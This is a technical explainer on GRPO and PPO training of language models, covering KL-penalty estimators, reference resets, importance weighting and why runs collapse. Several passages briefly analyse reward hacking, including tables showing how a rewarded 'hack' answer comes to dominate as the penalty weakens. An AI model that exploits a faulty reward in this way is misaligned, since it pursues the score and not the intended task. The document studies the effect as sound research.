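PPO's value function is usually a model about as large as the policy, and it is hard to train because the reward model typically scores only the end of an answer. GRPO avoids both problems by using the group's average reward instead. PPO also subtracts the KL penalty from the reward at each token, so the penalty affects how the advantages are calculated. The DeepSeek team put the penalty in the loss to keep that calculation simple. Training with β = 0.04 on about 144,000 questions raised accuracy from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K (grade-school problems) and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH (competition problems).

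### Small differences become large advantages

Suppose a group has four answers with scores of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the advantages are

(1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73 and (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58

Now suppose the scores are 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.50. The average is 0.5025 and the standard deviation is 0.00433. The advantages are again +1.73 and −0.58.

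If the score comes from checking the final answer, the first group has one right answer and three wrong ones, so a strong push towards the right one makes sense. In the second group, a lead of 0.01 from a learned reward model may be just noise, but the policy gets an equally strong push. The advantages are all zero only when the scores tie exactly, and learned scores almost never do.

Normalisation also weakens the KL penalty most where the scores are closest together. Dividing the reward by the standard deviation s, but not the penalty, changes their relative weight in the same way as multiplying β by s. In the original units of reward, a β of 0.04 becomes 0.017 for the first group and 0.00017 for the second. Relative to the reward, the penalty is therefore a hundred times weaker in the second group, where the differences in score mean less.

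Even with accurate scores, the division changes which questions influence training most. A correct answer gets an advantage of +7.9 if it is the only one right out of 64, but +1 if half are right. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the report on a later DeepSeek model, drops the division and subtracts only the average. The group with near-identical scores then gets advantages of +0.0075 and −0.0025.

GRPO also divides each answer's contribution to the loss by the answer's length. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) identified this as a bias that can make incorrect answers progressively longer, because each token in a long wrong answer gets a weaker correction. If a wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58, each token is weighted by −0.0058 in a 100-token answer but only −0.00058 in a 1,000-token one. The paper proposed a corrected version called Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right").

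### The case for removing the penalty

In March 2025, ByteDance and Tsinghua University released *DAPO*, a modified form of GRPO with no KL term. It replaces the reward model with a check of the final answer. *DAPO* argues that RLHF tries to change a model's behaviour without moving it far from its starting point, but that training a model to reason at length moves it a long way, so the KL penalty is unnecessary. This explains why a developer should expect drift, but doesn't show that the drift is harmless.

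A stronger argument for removing the penalty is that a check against a known answer, unlike a reward model, works equally well however much the policy changes. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* also dropped the penalty for this reason. Removing it saves memory and computation too, because the system no longer has to load a reference model and run it on every answer.

Starting from a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, DAPO reached 50% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for school students. Plain GRPO reached 30%, and DeepSeek's own training of the same model had reached 47% with twice as many steps. These figures are weak evidence about the effect of removing the KL penalty, because *DAPO* does not report a separate result for that change. It does report the effect of adding, one at a time, its changes to the handling of overlong answers, the clipping range, the averaging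 over tokens and the filtering of questions.

In *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence that training can work without the penalty. They trained Qwen models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters using PPO instead of GRPO, with no KL term in either the reward or the loss. The reward was 1 if the model's answer matched the known answer and 0 otherwise. Training was stable at every size, and the largest model outperformed DeepSeek's comparable model on three tests of mathematics and science after a tenth as many steps.

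Hu and colleagues' result shows that a KL penalty isn't necessary when the policy learns from its own current answers and a simple, accurate check scores them. It doesn't extend to learned rewards or to training on older answers. They made one policy update per batch of answers, so the training data was always current, and they kept the reward simple because their early experiments suggested that complicated rewards could leave room for hacking.

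*AgentMath* (2025), which trains models to use tools while solving problems, cites DAPO and also leaves out the KL penalty to encourage exploration.

### The case for keeping it, and resetting the reference model

Some teams kept the penalty. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that training easily collapsed without it, and that a β of only 0.0001 was enough to prevent this. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) also keeps the penalty, to maintain variety in the policy's answers and to limit overfitting to misleading rewards.

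But a penalty measured from a fixed reference model eventually slows training, because as the policy drifts, the KL term takes up more of the loss and the updates shrink. *Scaling Up RL* addresses this with a *reference reset*. The training system periodically replaces the reference model with a recent copy of the policy and clears the optimiser's running averages, which determine the size and direction of its steps. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, credits the method to ProRL, a project on prolonged reinforcement learning, and reports that training usually stalls at a few hundred steps.

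GRPO's original form already included this idea. The full algorithm in *DeepSeekMath* copies the policy into the reference model at the start of each outer round. It also retrains the reward model on the policy's new answers, mixed with 10% of older data.

Under the formula for the best policy, one round at penalty β multiplies each answer's probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales. After a reset, the next round starts from the result and multiplies again, so the total factor after k rounds is exp(k · reward/β). *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) uses this derivation to show that k complete rounds at β give the same policy as one round at β/k. The table applies this to the example with a plain answer, a good answer and a hack.

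| Complete rounds at β = 5 | Equivalent β with no reset | Hack | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2.5% | 0.43 |
| 3 | 1.67 | 13% | 0.47 |
| 5 | 1 | 47% | 0.34 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 98% | 0.01 |

With resets, β limits how fast the policy moves but no longer limits how far it can go. A developer wants this when the reward is correct. For a reward of 1 or 0, *Enabling Token-wise Importance Sampling in Off-Policy RLVR with Proximal KL Regularization* (2026) shows that each complete round adds 1/β to the log-odds of success. At β = 1, a policy that solves a problem 10% of the time would rise to 23% after one round, 45% after two and 69% after three. When the reward is faulty, the log-odds of a rewarded hack rise by the same amount each round.

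In practice, rounds usually stop before reaching their optimum, so the equivalence is only approximate. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking*, resets and a lower β gave similar learned rewards, but resets gave a significantly higher true reward. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) gives a reason to prefer several strongly penalised rounds to one weakly penalised round. A strong penalty keeps the policy close both to the model that wrote the answers and to the round's target, which limits the noise in the updates. For example, if β equals the range of the rewards, one round can change the odds between two answers by a factor of at most 2.7.

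But a stronger penalty doesn't always make training steadier. *Few-Shot Vision-Language Reasoning for Satellite Imagery via Verifiable Rewards* (2025) compares GRPO at β = 0.04, the original default, with β = 0.001. The larger value did slightly worse on three of four tests. It also made answers suddenly much longer for about 200 steps, and many of those answers were nonsense. A penalty for leaving the reference model should discourage this. One possible cause is how GRPO estimates the KL divergence.

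### Two ways to estimate the same divergence

Write π and π_ref for the probabilities that the policy and the reference model give to a token sampled from the policy. The simplest estimate of the KL divergence is the log-ratio:

k1 = log(π / π_ref)

The average of the log ratio between the policy's and the reference model's token probabilities is the KL divergence by definition, so the log ratio is an *unbiased* estimate. But it is negative whenever the policy makes a token less likely than the reference model does, and a true KL divergence can't be negative.

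The other common estimate, which John Schulman popularised in an online note, adds something whose average is known. Write u for π_ref/π. Its average over the policy's tokens is

Σ π · (π_ref / π) = Σ π_ref = 1

So u − 1 averages zero, and adding it to k1 leaves the average unchanged:

k3 = u − 1 − log u

k3 is never negative, because log u is never larger than u − 1. When the policy is close to the reference model, u is close to 1, so u − 1 and log u nearly cancel, and k3 varies much less than k1 from one token to the next. *DeepSeekMath* uses k3 for GRPO. Another estimate, k2, is half the square of log u. It is biased but accurate when the two models are close.

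The advantage of k3 disappears when they are far apart. Take a token to which the reference model gives a probability of 0.5 and the policy only 0.001. Then u = 500, and

k1 = log(0.001 / 0.5) = −6.2

k3 = 500 − 1 − 6.2 ≈ 493

To see how this affects the average, suppose there is only one other token, with a probability of 0.5 under the reference model and 0.999 under the policy.

| | k1 | k2 | k3 |
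|---|---|---|---|
| Rare token (0.1% of samples) | −6.2 | 19.3 | 493 |
| Common token (99.9% of samples) | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Average | 0.685 | 0.26 | 0.685 |
| Standard deviation | 0.22 | 0.60 | 15.6 |

Both k1 and k3 average 0.685 nats, which is the true KL divergence, but k3 varies about 70 times as much. More than two-thirds of its average comes from a token that the policy samples once in a thousand times. That token is missing from about 90% of batches of 100 tokens, and the k3 estimate is then 0.19. When the token does appear, the estimate jumps to about 5 or more.

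### A correct estimate with the wrong gradient

Training needs the *gradient* of the KL divergence, which gives the direction in which to change the policy's parameters. Besides being noisy, an estimate of the divergence can have a gradient that is wrong on average, even when the estimate itself is right on average.

Let k be any of these estimates. Its average under the policy is Σ π · k, and the policy's parameters affect both factors. They change the value of k for a given token, and they change how often the policy writes that token. By the product rule, and because the gradient of π equals π times the gradient of log π,

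gradient of average k = average of (gradient of k) + average of (k · gradient of log π)

When a developer puts k in the loss, standard software differentiates k but treats the sampled tokens as fixed data, so it computes only the first part. When a developer subtracts k from the reward, the software treats k as a plain number and computes only the second part.

For k1, the first part is the average gradient of log π, because the reference model doesn't depend on the policy's parameters. This is

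Σ π · (gradient of log π) = Σ (gradient of π) = gradient of (Σ π) = gradient of 1 = 0

The probabilities always sum to 1, so the gradient of their sum is zero. Putting k1 in the loss therefore adds noise but no penalty, for any β and any reference model. All of the true gradient is in the second part, which PPO computes when it subtracts k1 from the reward.

Putting k3 in the loss gives a different result. The gradient of k3 is (1 − u) times the gradient of log π. The average of the 1 is zero, as before, and the remaining part is

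−Σ π · (π_ref / π) · (gradient of log π) = −Σ π_ref · (gradient of log π)

This is the gradient of KL(π_ref ‖ π), the divergence with its arguments swapped. Tang and Munos point out that the penalty in GRPO is therefore an accident, because it comes entirely from the added u − 1 term, which was meant only to reduce noise.

Each version multiplies the gradient of log π by a number. A negative number raises the token's probability and a positive one lowers it. The table shows this number for the rare token above, which now has almost no probability under the policy, and the gradient each version computes on average.

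| Version | Multiplier | Rare token | Average gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | log(π/π_ref) | −6.2 | KL(π ‖ π_ref), as intended |
| k2 in the loss | log(π/π_ref) | −6.2 | KL(π ‖ π_ref), as intended |
| k1 in the loss | 1 | 1 | Zero |
| k3 in the loss | 1 − π_ref/π | −499 | KL(π_ref ‖ π) |
| k3 in the reward | k3 | 493 | The intended gradient minus that of KL(π_ref ‖ π) |

Of the three estimates, only the biased one, k2, has the right gradient when used in the loss. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, prove that k2 in the loss is equivalent to k1 in the reward when the policy trains on its own fresh answers. They describe k3 in the loss as a first-order approximation of both, because log u is close to u − 1 when u is close to 1.

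The approximation fails in both directions. If a token is likely under the reference model but has almost no probability under the policy, k3 in the loss pulls it back 80 times as hard as intended in this example, and the pull has no upper limit. If the policy has instead raised a one-in-a-million token to 50%, the intended multiplier is 13.1, but k3's multiplier can never exceed 1. This second case includes hacks that the reference model almost never wrote.

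### What the swapped penalty allows

Swapping the arguments changes the best policy. Tang and Munos give the formula for the swapped version:

π_best(y) = β · π_ref(y) / (λ − r(y))

where λ is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to 1. The reward is no longer inside an exponential. The next table compares the two penalties in the example with three answers, treating each whole answer as a single choice.

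| β | Hack, intended penalty | Hack, swapped penalty | True reward, intended | True reward, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5% | 6.7% | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| 1 | 47% | 78% | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 98% | 89% | 0.01 | 0.05 |

The difference is much larger if the reference model writes the hack only once in a million answers. At β = 1, the best policy gives the hack less than 0.01% of the time under the intended penalty, but 78% of the time under the swapped one. The swapped divergence is an average over the reference model's answers, so it measures how much less likely the policy has made those answers and hardly depends on how rare the hack was under the reference model.

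These are optimal policies, and in a training run the policy would have to sample the one-in-a-million hack before learning it. Real GRPO also works token by token, and as Tang and Munos note, its penalty doesn't exactly match any divergence between whole answers. The example still shows that k3 in the loss is poorly suited to the penalty's original purpose of keeping a policy away from text outside the reward model's training data.

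### Testing the versions on language models

Tang and Munos found that the choice between k3 in the loss and the correct gradient matters little when the policy stays close to the reference model. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on MATH with a small β, the two gave about the same reward for a given amount of drift, while k1 in the loss gave the least. They also trained the 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter model, where the KL divergence was large. The correct gradient steadily reduced the divergence, but k3 in the loss made little progress.

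The second experiment also exposed a fault in computing the penalty separately at each token, which ignores the token's effect on later tokens and their KL terms. The correct multiplier for a token is the sum of log(π/π_ref) from that token to the end of the answer, and using this sum reduced the divergence even faster. Subtracting k1 from the reward can account for these later effects, because the rewards of later tokens count towards the return of earlier ones.

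*A Comedy of Estimators* is the most systematic comparison. It covers four configurations, with k1 or k3 in either the reward or the loss, and trains Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 MATH questions with β at 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. It tests the models on two sets of mathematics problems and on college-level physics, chemistry and biology.

| Configuration | Training | Test results |
|---|---|---|
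| k1 in the reward | Stable | Best |
| k3 in the loss (GRPO) | Stable | Lower than k1 in the reward on every test |
| k1 in the loss | Often unstable | Like no penalty when stable |
| k3 in the reward | Partial or complete collapse at every β | Not compared |

The multiplier of 493 on the rare token explains the collapse with k3 in the reward. Its sign is wrong, so once the policy rarely produces a token, this version makes that token even less likely. Near the reference model, the two divergences behave almost identically and their gradients cancel, so there is almost no penalty at first.

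At β = 0.05, using k1 in the reward instead of k3 in the loss gave Qwen average relative gains of 6% on mathematics and 19% on the science subjects, and gave Llama 16% on mathematics and 4% on science. Putting an estimate in both the reward and the loss supplies both parts of the gradient. With this correction, k3 also beat GRPO's version, which uses k3 only in the loss.

The size of the advantage is hard to interpret because the comparison used the same β for both versions, which doesn't make the penalties equally strong. Lower values of β gave higher scores with either version. The policies trained with k3 in the loss also stayed closer to the reference model, measured by KL(π_ref ‖ π), and their answers were more varied. Part of the gap could therefore come from k3 holding the policy back more. A fairer test would tune β separately for each version. The team acknowledges that its measurements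 of drift and variety don't explain the gap.

Liu and colleagues tested k2 in the loss on a Qwen mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters, at β = 0.5. It kept the policy's probabilities closer to the reference model's than k3 did, and rewards and answer lengths fluctuated less. In their runs, k1 in the loss was almost indistinguishable from no penalty. *A Comedy of Estimators* found that k1 in the loss was often unstable, particularly with Llama. The two results are compatible, because a term that adds only noise may disrupt training in some setups but not others.

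### DeepSeek's correction

DeepSeek, which had introduced k3 in the loss, changed it in *DeepSeek-V3.2*. The new term multiplies k3 by the ratio that GRPO already uses for clipping:

corrected term = (π / π_old) · k3

where π_old is the probability under the version of the policy that wrote the answer. The ratio fixes two problems. After the first update on a batch, the answers come from a slightly older policy, and the ratio reweights them to match the current one. Liu and colleagues had noted that most implementations omit this correction for a KL term in the loss.

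The ratio also contains the policy's own probability, so the software now differentiates both factors and recovers the missing part of the gradient. The multiplier becomes

(π / π_old) · [k3 + (1 − u)] = (π / π_old) · log(π / π_ref)

The large terms cancel. For the rare token, 493 − 499 ≈ −6.2, as intended. The correction works even for the first update on a batch, when the ratio equals 1, because the ratio's gradient isn't zero. It treats each token separately, so it doesn't account for each token's effect on later tokens.

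The DeepSeek team explains that the old version gave unlimited weight to tokens that had become much less likely than under the reference model. The resulting noise built up, degraded the policy's answers and made training unstable. The team's description of the method includes no experiment that isolates the correction. The team also reports that different subjects need different values of β, and that a weak penalty, or none, can work better for mathematics.

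### What the earlier evidence still supports

The wrong gradient affects any comparison in which GRPO's usual penalty did worse than a smaller one or none at all. Such a comparison shows that k3 in the loss was unhelpful, but the intended penalty might have done better. The unstable run on satellite images may be an example. If it used GRPO's standard term, the occasional huge multipliers could have caused the sudden burst of long answers, though nobody has tested this. Results from runs without a penalty, such as the stable training by Hu and colleagues, are unaffected.

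The case against the penalty for mathematics and programming still holds after the gradient is corrected. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, lower values of β did better even with k1 in the reward. Among the runs that trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to predict the inputs and outputs of programs, those without any penalty did best. But when training used answers from much older versions of the policy, both stable forms of the penalty prevented instability that appeared without one.

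All of these comparisons used verifiable rewards, so they can't show whether the penalty helps when a learned reward has faults to exploit. The older evidence on that comes from PPO. Stiennon and colleagues and the InstructGPT team subtracted k1 from the reward, which gives the intended gradient. If Gao and colleagues used the same standard method, their finding that the penalty worked like early stopping doesn't depend on the mistake in GRPO. But the finding may not apply to GRPO with k3 in the loss, because that penalty is different.

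The evidence for reference resets is similarly uncertain, because sources disagree about which KL estimator ProRL used. Liu and colleagues state that it used k2, whose gradient is correct, while *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* gives it the same multiplier as GRPO. *Scaling Up RL* uses k3 with its resets. With k3, some of the stalling that resets fix could come from the estimator's excessive pull on abandoned tokens, and a correct penalty might need fewer resets.

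Researchers hadn't settled on one practice by 2026. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) leaves out the KL term, while *Enabling Token-wise Importance Sampling in Off-Policy RLVR with Proximal KL Regularization* keeps it but computes it against a reference model that is refreshed during training.

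## 2025 to 2026: why GRPO runs collapse

GRPO runs can improve for hundreds of steps and then fail quickly. The reward falls towards zero, the answers turn into nonsense, and the damage is often permanent. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (2025) reports that returning to an earlier checkpoint doesn't fix such a run, even with different clipping ranges, longer answers or new prompts. Most of the published collapses happened with verifiable rewards, so faults in a learned reward model can't explain them. One explanation is that the software that generates the answers and the software that trains on them compute different probabilities for the same tokens. Another is that GRPO's updates make correct answers less likely.

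### What a collapse looks like

In *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen models with 3 and 7 billion parameters to answer questions using a search engine. Plain GRPO collapsed within 300 steps on all four models. The table shows the typical course of a collapse.

| Measurement | Steps 60 to 120 | After about step 120 |
|---|---|---|
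| Log-probability of correct answers | Falls slowly | Falls steeply |
| Reward | Still rises | Starts to fall |
| Entropy | Rises slowly | Rises steeply |
| Size of the gradient | Steady | Surges |

The first sign came even earlier, when the log-probability of correct answers stayed flat while the reward rose. The reward began to fall before the gradient exploded, so a developer who monitors only the gradient will notice the problem late.

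Entropy is harder to interpret because different papers report it moving in opposite directions. A steep rise means that the policy is spreading its probability over many tokens and writing nearly random text. *PrAg-PO* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports sharp spikes of this kind in mathematics training, but *Probing RLVR Training Instability through the Lens of Objective-Level Hacking* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that entropy fell in unstable runs.

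The three KL divergences differ in how useful they are as warnings. Divergence from the reference model should rise in a collapse, because the reference model would almost never write near-random text, but it also rises in a healthy run that learns to reason at length. Many teams train without a KL penalty and may not measure this divergence. Divergence from the policy's recent version doesn't help if the system makes one update per batch, because the two policies are then identical when it computes the update.

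The divergence between the two programs is more informative. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that this divergence grew during training and was almost always abnormally high in the runs that collapsed.

### Two programs, two policies

Because their rounding errors differ, the program that writes the answers (the sampler) and the one that computes the updates (the trainer) act as slightly different policies, so training is never fully on-policy. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits the full correction for a token into two ratios:

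new trainer probability / sampler probability = (new trainer / old trainer) × (old trainer / sampler)

Clipping limits the first ratio, which measures the effect of the updates. It does nothing about the second, which measures the mismatch.

*LongCat-Next* (2026), the report on a model that turns several media into tokens, describes an extreme mismatch. The sampler gave some tokens a probability above 0.4 while the trainer gave them about 0.01. For the other tokens in the same answer, the two probabilities differed by only about 0.001. If an update raises the trainer's probability for one of the mismatched tokens from 0.010 to 0.011, the ratio of its new probability to its old one is 1.1. This is well inside the usual clipping band, so clipping has no effect. But the ratio of the trainer's old probability to the sampler's is 0.025. The sampler writes the token 40 times as often as the trainer's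 policy would, so the trainer also adjusts it 40 times too often.

One such token can ruin an answer, because every later token depends on it. The LongCat-Next team counted the answers in each batch that contained at least one token with a gap above 0.4. This count rose with entropy and gradient size.

Mixture-of-experts models are especially prone to this. Unlike ordinary "dense" models, they have a router in each layer that picks a few of many small networks, called experts, to process each token. If two experts are nearly tied for the last slot, a rounding error can change which one the router picks, and that can change the output a lot.

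Ma and colleagues measured the effect on a Qwen mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters. They had it answer 2,048 mathematics problems and passed the answers, about 20 million tokens, through the trainer. About 10% of the routers chose different experts in the two programs, and 94% of tokens had a different expert in at least one layer. The KL divergence was 0.0015 nats per token, compared with 0.0006 for a dense model with 8 billion parameters. The answers averaged about 10,000 tokens, so the divergence over a whole answer is roughly 15 nats for the mixture-of-experts model and 6 nats for the dense model.

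The gap then grew during training. In one GRPO run, the two probabilities differed by more than a factor of two for over 10% of tokens after step 60, which is when the run collapsed. In runs where Ma and colleagues forced both programs to use the same experts, the share of such tokens stayed below 0.01%.

### Why the gap grows

Dong and colleagues propose that training itself widens the gap, because the mismatch changes what GRPO maximises. This would explain why the gap grows even though both programs receive the same parameters after every step, which gives rounding errors no obvious way to accumulate.

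Write X for a token's contribution to the objective and ρ for the trainer's probability divided by the sampler's. The system averages X over the sampler's tokens when it should average over the trainer's. Under the trainer's policy, 1/ρ averages 1, which gives

average of X over the sampler's tokens = average of X over the trainer's tokens + covariance of X and 1/ρ

The last term is unrelated to answer quality. Training can increase it by moving the parameters to values where the programs disagree in a favourable pattern. Dong and colleagues call this *objective-level hacking*, by analogy with reward hacking, but it can happen even when the reward is perfect.

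The formula shows that such an incentive exists, but not that it is strong enough to matter. To test this, Dong and colleagues started from a setup in which the gap stayed stable and multiplied the weight of every token with a probability below 10% by 1.2, 2 or 3. The gap began to grow in all three cases, and it grew faster with larger multipliers. Reducing the weights of these tokens had the same effect, but random weights that averaged 1 did not. The cause therefore seems to be a consistent bias in the weights rather than noise alone.

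Clipping can also cause such a bias, because it removes only some of an answer's tokens from the update. The gap grew faster when Dong and colleagues narrowed the upper half of the clipping band from 0.28 to 0.2, a change that is supposed to make training safer. This happened even though clipping affected fewer than 0.4% of tokens.

The process reinforces itself. The two programs disagree most about unlikely tokens, and as the gap grows, so does the bias. This may be why restarting from an earlier checkpoint doesn't save a run, since its parameters may already have moved in the wrong direction. The gap grew much more slowly in a dense model, where the standard deviation of ρ rose from 0.0106 to 0.0108, than in the mixture-of-experts model, where it rose from 0.0142 to 0.0266 over the same number of steps. However, the two models had different training data. Dong and colleagues accept that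 other mechanisms may also contribute to collapse.

### Correct answers that lose probability

Deng and colleagues attribute the collapse of their search runs to what they call *lazy likelihood displacement*, in which GRPO updates fail to make correct answers more likely, or even make them less likely, while also lowering the probability of incorrect answers. This is the GRPO counterpart of likelihood displacement in DPO.

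The condition is almost the same as in DPO. Take a group with one right answer, whose advantage is +1.73, and three wrong ones with −0.58 each. Let g_c be the gradient of the right answer's log-probability and g_1, g_2 and g_3 those of the wrong answers. A small update of size η changes the right answer's log-probability by about

η · [1.73 · ‖g_c‖² − 0.58 · (g_c·g_1 + g_c·g_2 + g_c·g_3)]

Since 3 × 0.58 is about 1.73, the right answer becomes less likely whenever the average of the three dot products is larger than ‖g_c‖². This happens when the wrong answers resemble the right one and have larger gradients. Unlikely tokens produce large gradients because the gradient with respect to a token's own score is 1 minus its probability, which is 0.05 for a token at 95% and 0.9 for one at 10%.

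Training with a search engine tends to meet both conditions. A wrong answer often begins with a good search and goes wrong later, but GRPO gives every token in the answer the same negative advantage. By step 140, about 60% of wrong answers began with a search that found the same documents as a correct answer's search. The search results are also text the model didn't write, and each further round of searching lowered the probability the model gave to what it wrote next.

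The effect reinforces itself because less likely answers produce larger gradients, which push their probabilities down further. Deng and colleagues checked this one question at a time by restoring the model, making one GRPO update on that question and measuring how the probability of its correct answers changed. Between steps 120 and 140, that probability fell on more than half of the questions.

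LLDS, the proposed remedy, adds a penalty when an update makes a model's action, such as a search query, less likely. The penalty applies only to answers with an advantage of zero or more, and only to the tokens that lost probability. With a penalty weight of 0.2, all four models trained without collapsing. A weight of 0.01 only delayed one collapse from about step 200 to step 220. On seven question-answering tests, the 7-billion-parameter base model averaged 0.48 with LLDS, compared with 0.35 for an earlier team's best checkpoint before collapse. Using that checkpoint avoids exaggerating the gain by comparing LLDS with a collapsed model.

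### Which explanation fits which run

Rising entropy and exploding gradients can't separate the two explanations, because both predict them. Other observations are more useful:

- **PPO is more stable than GRPO on search tasks.** Deng and colleagues point out that the mismatch account doesn't explain this. PPO's value function can give a good search a different advantage from the bad reasoning that follows it, which would reduce displacement. PPO differs from GRPO in other ways too, so this shows that a mismatch doesn't always cause collapse, but not that it is harmless.
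- **Making both programs use the same experts prevents collapse in mixture-of-experts models.** This leaves the advantages unchanged, so displacement alone can't explain those collapses.
- **LLDS prevents collapse in search training without changing either program.** The models were dense, and in Dong and colleagues' mathematics runs the mismatch barely grew in a dense model.
- **Sequence-level ratios work in some settings and not in others.** GSPO, the method introduced by *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, was stable in Ma and colleagues' mathematics runs but collapsed in Deng and colleagues' search training.

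The evidence suggests that GRPO runs collapse for at least two reasons. Mismatch appears to be the main cause in mixture-of-experts models, and displacement the main cause in search training. The two may also reinforce each other, because displacement makes correct answers less likely and the two programs disagree most on unlikely tokens. A direct test would track both the mismatch and the probability of correct answers in the same runs, then remove one cause at a time.

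### What each remedy corrects

**Importance weights** multiply each token's contribution by the mismatch ratio, which is usually capped. In the LongCat-Next example, the weight of 0.025 would almost remove the bad token from the update. This corrects the bias in the objective but doesn't reduce the mismatch between the programs. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* notes that the weight corrects only the choice of the next token. It doesn't account for how likely the trainer's policy was to reach the preceding text, so tokens that follow a bad one can still carry a misleading signal.

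**Routing replay** removes the largest source of mismatch in mixture-of-experts models. The sampler records which experts it used, and the trainer uses the same ones. The trainer still computes each chosen expert's weight itself, so the router continues to learn. In Ma and colleagues' tests, this halved the initial KL divergence, to about the level of the dense model, and slowed training by about 3%. *DeepSeek-V3.2* calls the same technique crucial for stability and says DeepSeek has used it since an earlier version of the model.

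**Sequence-level ratios** replace token-level ratios in GSPO. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* argues that a ratio based on one sampled token can't correct a whole distribution and mostly adds noise. Because the reward is for the whole answer, GSPO takes the geometric mean of the token ratios and clips that instead. The clipping range is very narrow, about 0.9997 to 1.0004 in the experiments by Ma and colleagues and by Dong and colleagues. For a 1,000-token answer, this lets the probability of the whole answer change by a factor of 0.74 to 1.49.

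In Dong and colleagues' runs, GSPO clipped between 8% and 15% of the data, far more than token-level clipping did, yet the gap between the programs didn't grow abnormally. They take this as indirect evidence that uneven weights within an answer are the problem. But GSPO's averaging can hide a single bad token, as *LongCat-Next* warns. One token with a mismatch ratio of 0.025 lowers the geometric mean of a 10,000-token answer by only 0.04%.

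The table gives Ma and colleagues' results for the Qwen model. Each run lasted up to 180 steps, and the score is the best average over four mathematics tests. "Fine-tuned" means the model had first learned to imitate example answers.

| Starting model | Updates per batch | Method | Collapse | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | 1 | GRPO | Step 60 | 62.2 |
| Fine-tuned | 1 | GRPO with capped weights | Step 105 | 66.2 |
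| Fine-tuned | 1 | GRPO with routing replay | None | 71.8 |
| Base | 1 | GRPO | Step 105 | 61.7 |
| Base | 1 | GRPO with capped weights | None | 69.2 |
| Base | 1 | GRPO with routing replay | None | 70.7 |
| Fine-tuned | 8 | GRPO | Step 120 | 48.8 |
| Fine-tuned | 8 | GSPO | None | 66.8 |
| Fine-tuned | 8 | GRPO with routing replay | None | 68.1 |
| Fine-tuned | 8 | GSPO with routing replay | None | 69.0 |

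Routing replay did best with one update per batch, and adding capped weights to it brought no clear gain. Routing replay also prevented a collapse in a separate test on software engineering tasks. The scores come from single runs, so differences of one or two points between stable methods may be due to chance.

**Masking** discards some answers altogether. *DeepSeek-V3.2* drops an answer from the reward part of the loss if its advantage is negative and

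average over its tokens of log(sampler probability / current trainer probability) > δ

where δ is a threshold that the developer sets. Because the formula uses the sampler's own probabilities, it catches both mismatch and drift caused by earlier updates on the same batch. The DeepSeek team's reason for masking only failures is that a model learns most from its own mistakes, while a failure it would no longer produce can mislead it. Pushing down an answer that is already unlikely also causes the most squeezing, as in DPO. The mask improved stability in some of the team's runs. Like GSPO's ratio, it uses an average over the answer, so one extreme token may not trigger it.

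DeepSeek also corrects a mismatch between the sampler and the trainer that developers create deliberately. Developers often have the sampler exclude the least likely tokens to keep the text clean, but the trainer still gives those tokens some probability. DeepSeek records which tokens the sampler excluded and excludes them in the trainer too.

**Checking the sampler after each update** guards against improvements that exist only in the trainer, which are of little use because users get their answers from the sampling software. In *The Mirage of Optimizing Training Policies*, Liang, Tang and colleagues (2026) use capped weights to compute an update, copy the new parameters to the sampler and have it answer a set of validation questions. The system undoes the update if the trainer favours good answers over bad ones noticeably more than the sampler does.

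The tests used dense Qwen models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, with 8-bit arithmetic in the sampler to make the mismatch large. Training degraded sharply or collapsed with plain GRPO, with a method that filters out extreme mismatches, and with a falling learning rate, but it stayed stable with the new method. Making fewer updates doesn't explain the result. On the 4-billion-parameter model, training still collapsed when 67% of updates were undone at random, but not when the check undid 54%. The check alone kept the model stable but produced a lower average score than plain GRPO's best, so it needs good updates to choose from.

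### What a KL penalty does

A KL penalty to the reference model can slow the policy's drift, though it doesn't bring the sampler and trainer closer together. Lu and colleagues compared β = 0.001 with β = 0.04 in GRPO training on competition mathematics, using models with 1.5 to 1.7 billion parameters. The larger value delayed the collapse but gave substantially lower accuracy, which they attribute to the policy staying too close to its starting point to explore. Testing only two values doesn't show whether one in between would have done better. If they used GRPO's usual penalty, its gradient also differed from that of the intended KL divergence.

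Lu and colleagues' own method delayed collapse without this drawback and without a KL penalty. It trains on 13 or 35 prompt templates and rewards the model for following each template's format. The models kept improving for longer than with plain GRPO or DAPO, in one case past 2,000 steps, but they could still collapse. When Lu and colleagues removed the format rewards, training collapsed at about step 1,500.

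In *Target Policy Optimization*, Kaddour (2026) found a case where the KL penalty was essential. A small transformer, trained from scratch, had to reverse a sequence of tokens and got a reward only if every token was right. With β = 0.04, GRPO ended with errors in 14.5% of sequences of length 7 and 27.6% of length 8. Without the penalty, the figures were 66.6% and 92.5%, and the error rate rose during training. At greater lengths the model learned almost nothing.

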